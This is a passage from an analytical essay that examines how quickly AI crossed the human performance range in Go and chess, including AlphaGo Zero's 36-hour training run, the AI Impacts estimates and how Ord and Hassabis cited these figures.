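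In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the argument also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computation to beat more specialised programs. Language models are more relevant to Hanson's question than Go programs are, because a single model can do many kinds of task.

The rating scale matters more for another part of Hanson's view, that single innovations seldom bring big gains and most value comes from many small ones. He argued this in *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier response to progress in Go. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports in its summary *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence.

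DeepMind's tests of network designs may be such an example, since two changes together added about 1,200 Elo points. Even if self-play inflated that gain fivefold, the real gain would be about 240 points, which is still large.

### Thirty years and 36 hours

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), from AI Impacts, measured the speed of progress in years and found that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to above the best humans. The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest, though this estimate relies on informed guesses because early programs seldom played in human tournaments.

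Grace's end date of 2017 relies on two match results. AlphaGo Master's three wins over Ke Jie that May don't prove that it was the stronger player. But AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, so Grace reasoned that Zero would win most of its games against Ke Jie as long as Master could win more than 11% of its games against him.

This calculation assumes that Elo differences add. If self-play had inflated AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master fivefold, Master would have needed to win about 40% of its games against Ke Jie instead of 11%. Master's record against professionals makes even a 40% win rate very likely, and an error of a year or two would barely change a total of 30 years.

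The answer for Go depends heavily on where the measurement starts:

| Stretch of progress in Go | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Human beginner to above the best human | 1987 or earlier to 2017 | at least 30 years |
| Introduction of Monte Carlo tree search to the win over Lee Sedol | 2006 to March 2016 | about 10 years |
| Needing four handicap stones against top professionals to the win over Lee Sedol | 2014 to March 2016 | about 2 years |
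| Win over Fan Hui to the win over Lee Sedol | October 2015 to March 2016 | 5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero's training, from random play to passing AlphaGo Lee | one training run | 36 hours |

The 2006 and 2014 dates come from SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech history of AlphaGo. Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom introduced, originally judged a position by playing many quick random games from it. This method brought Go programs to the level of experienced amateurs.

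The 30-year and 36-hour figures are compatible, though the first is about 7,300 times as long. The 30 years include the time people spent finding a method that worked, while the 36 hours count only training time in one run of a method DeepMind already had. AlphaGo Lee had also beaten Lee Sedol before AlphaGo Zero surpassed it, so the 36 hours don't measure how long AI took to overtake people at Go.

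AlphaGo's improvement in the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol is better evidence for Yudkowsky. The two players were about 590 Elo points apart on a list based mostly on games between people, so self-play inflation can't explain the improvement. The speed also surprised experts. SMARTmania reports that Lee Sedol studied the games against Fan Hui, judged that AlphaGo played like a top amateur and predicted that he would win easily. In 2014 Coulom thought a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây* notes that in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected AI to master Go around 2022.

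Some of this speed probably came from a sudden increase in money and staff. Go programs had little commercial value, so a large company could easily outspend everyone who had worked on them before. Progress might not accelerate as much in a field that already had heavy investment. Hanson's side can also point out that in the decades before DeepMind's work, programs had only reached "the level of human amateurs", as DeepMind put it in a quote in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*.

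Chess programs also took decades to cross the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800 Elo in 1957, and the engine Rybka passed the highest human rating in 2006, 49 years later. The starting figure comes from a graph with no stated source. The end date depends on Rybka's rating of 2,902 on the SSDF list, whose link to human ratings was already weak. But the top of that list rose by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so an error of 100 points would move the crossing by only about two years. Counting to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 would still give 40 years.

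The times for other tasks vary more. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to high professional level at draughts, and about 20 at the video game StarCraft. It gives only three years for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, but that was the time to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

Training time could matter more once a lab has a method that works. A system might then go from far below human level to far above it in a single training run lasting days, and nobody outside the lab would see the stage in between. This would require only a program that ends up stronger than humans and enough hardware to finish the run quickly. AlphaGo Zero's training hours don't indicate how long people will take to find such a method.

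AI systems could shorten that search by doing more of the research themselves. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher described rebuilding AlphaGo with modern AI tools and running an automated research loop on the project. According to Patel, language models can already run experiments and tune settings quite well, but they struggle to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends. Developers need those last two skills before a successful training run.

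### Later uses of the hours

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts 40 years of steady progress in chess, from 1957 to 1997, with AlphaZero's rise from novice to grandmaster in four hours. He adds that the same algorithm learned Go and "within eight hours far surpassed the abilities of any human". *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces these pages.

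The chess claim is cautious, since AlphaZero had passed Stockfish after four hours, and Stockfish was well above grandmaster level. The Go claim is too strong. After eight hours AlphaZero had only matched AlphaGo Lee, whose five games against Lee Sedol can't establish a large lead over humans. By 2018 DeepMind had also raised the time needed to match AlphaGo Lee to 30 hours. An extract from the book, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), omits the four-hour figure but keeps the eight-hour one.

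Ord's main point doesn't depend on either number. He considers AlphaZero's generality its most impressive feature, and one algorithm beating the strongest existing programs in several games is enough to show that generality. The training time is more relevant to his later warning that progress could come suddenly if developers ran the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware. AlphaZero's few hours of training, which depended on thousands of chips, are an example of this.

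Silver and colleagues claimed that AlphaZero reached superhuman play within 24 hours, but DeepMind's wording has since become less specific. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match in Seoul, Hassabis (2026) says only that AlphaZero learned to master chess "in a matter of hours". That is accurate for the hardware DeepMind used, whatever the exact shape of the rating curve. He also writes that AlphaZero beat the top human players, although neither AlphaZero paper reports a game against a person.

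Hassabis recalls knowing in Seoul that the technology was ready for real scientific problems. DeepMind took until 2020, more than four years after the match, to solve protein structure prediction with AlphaFold 2.
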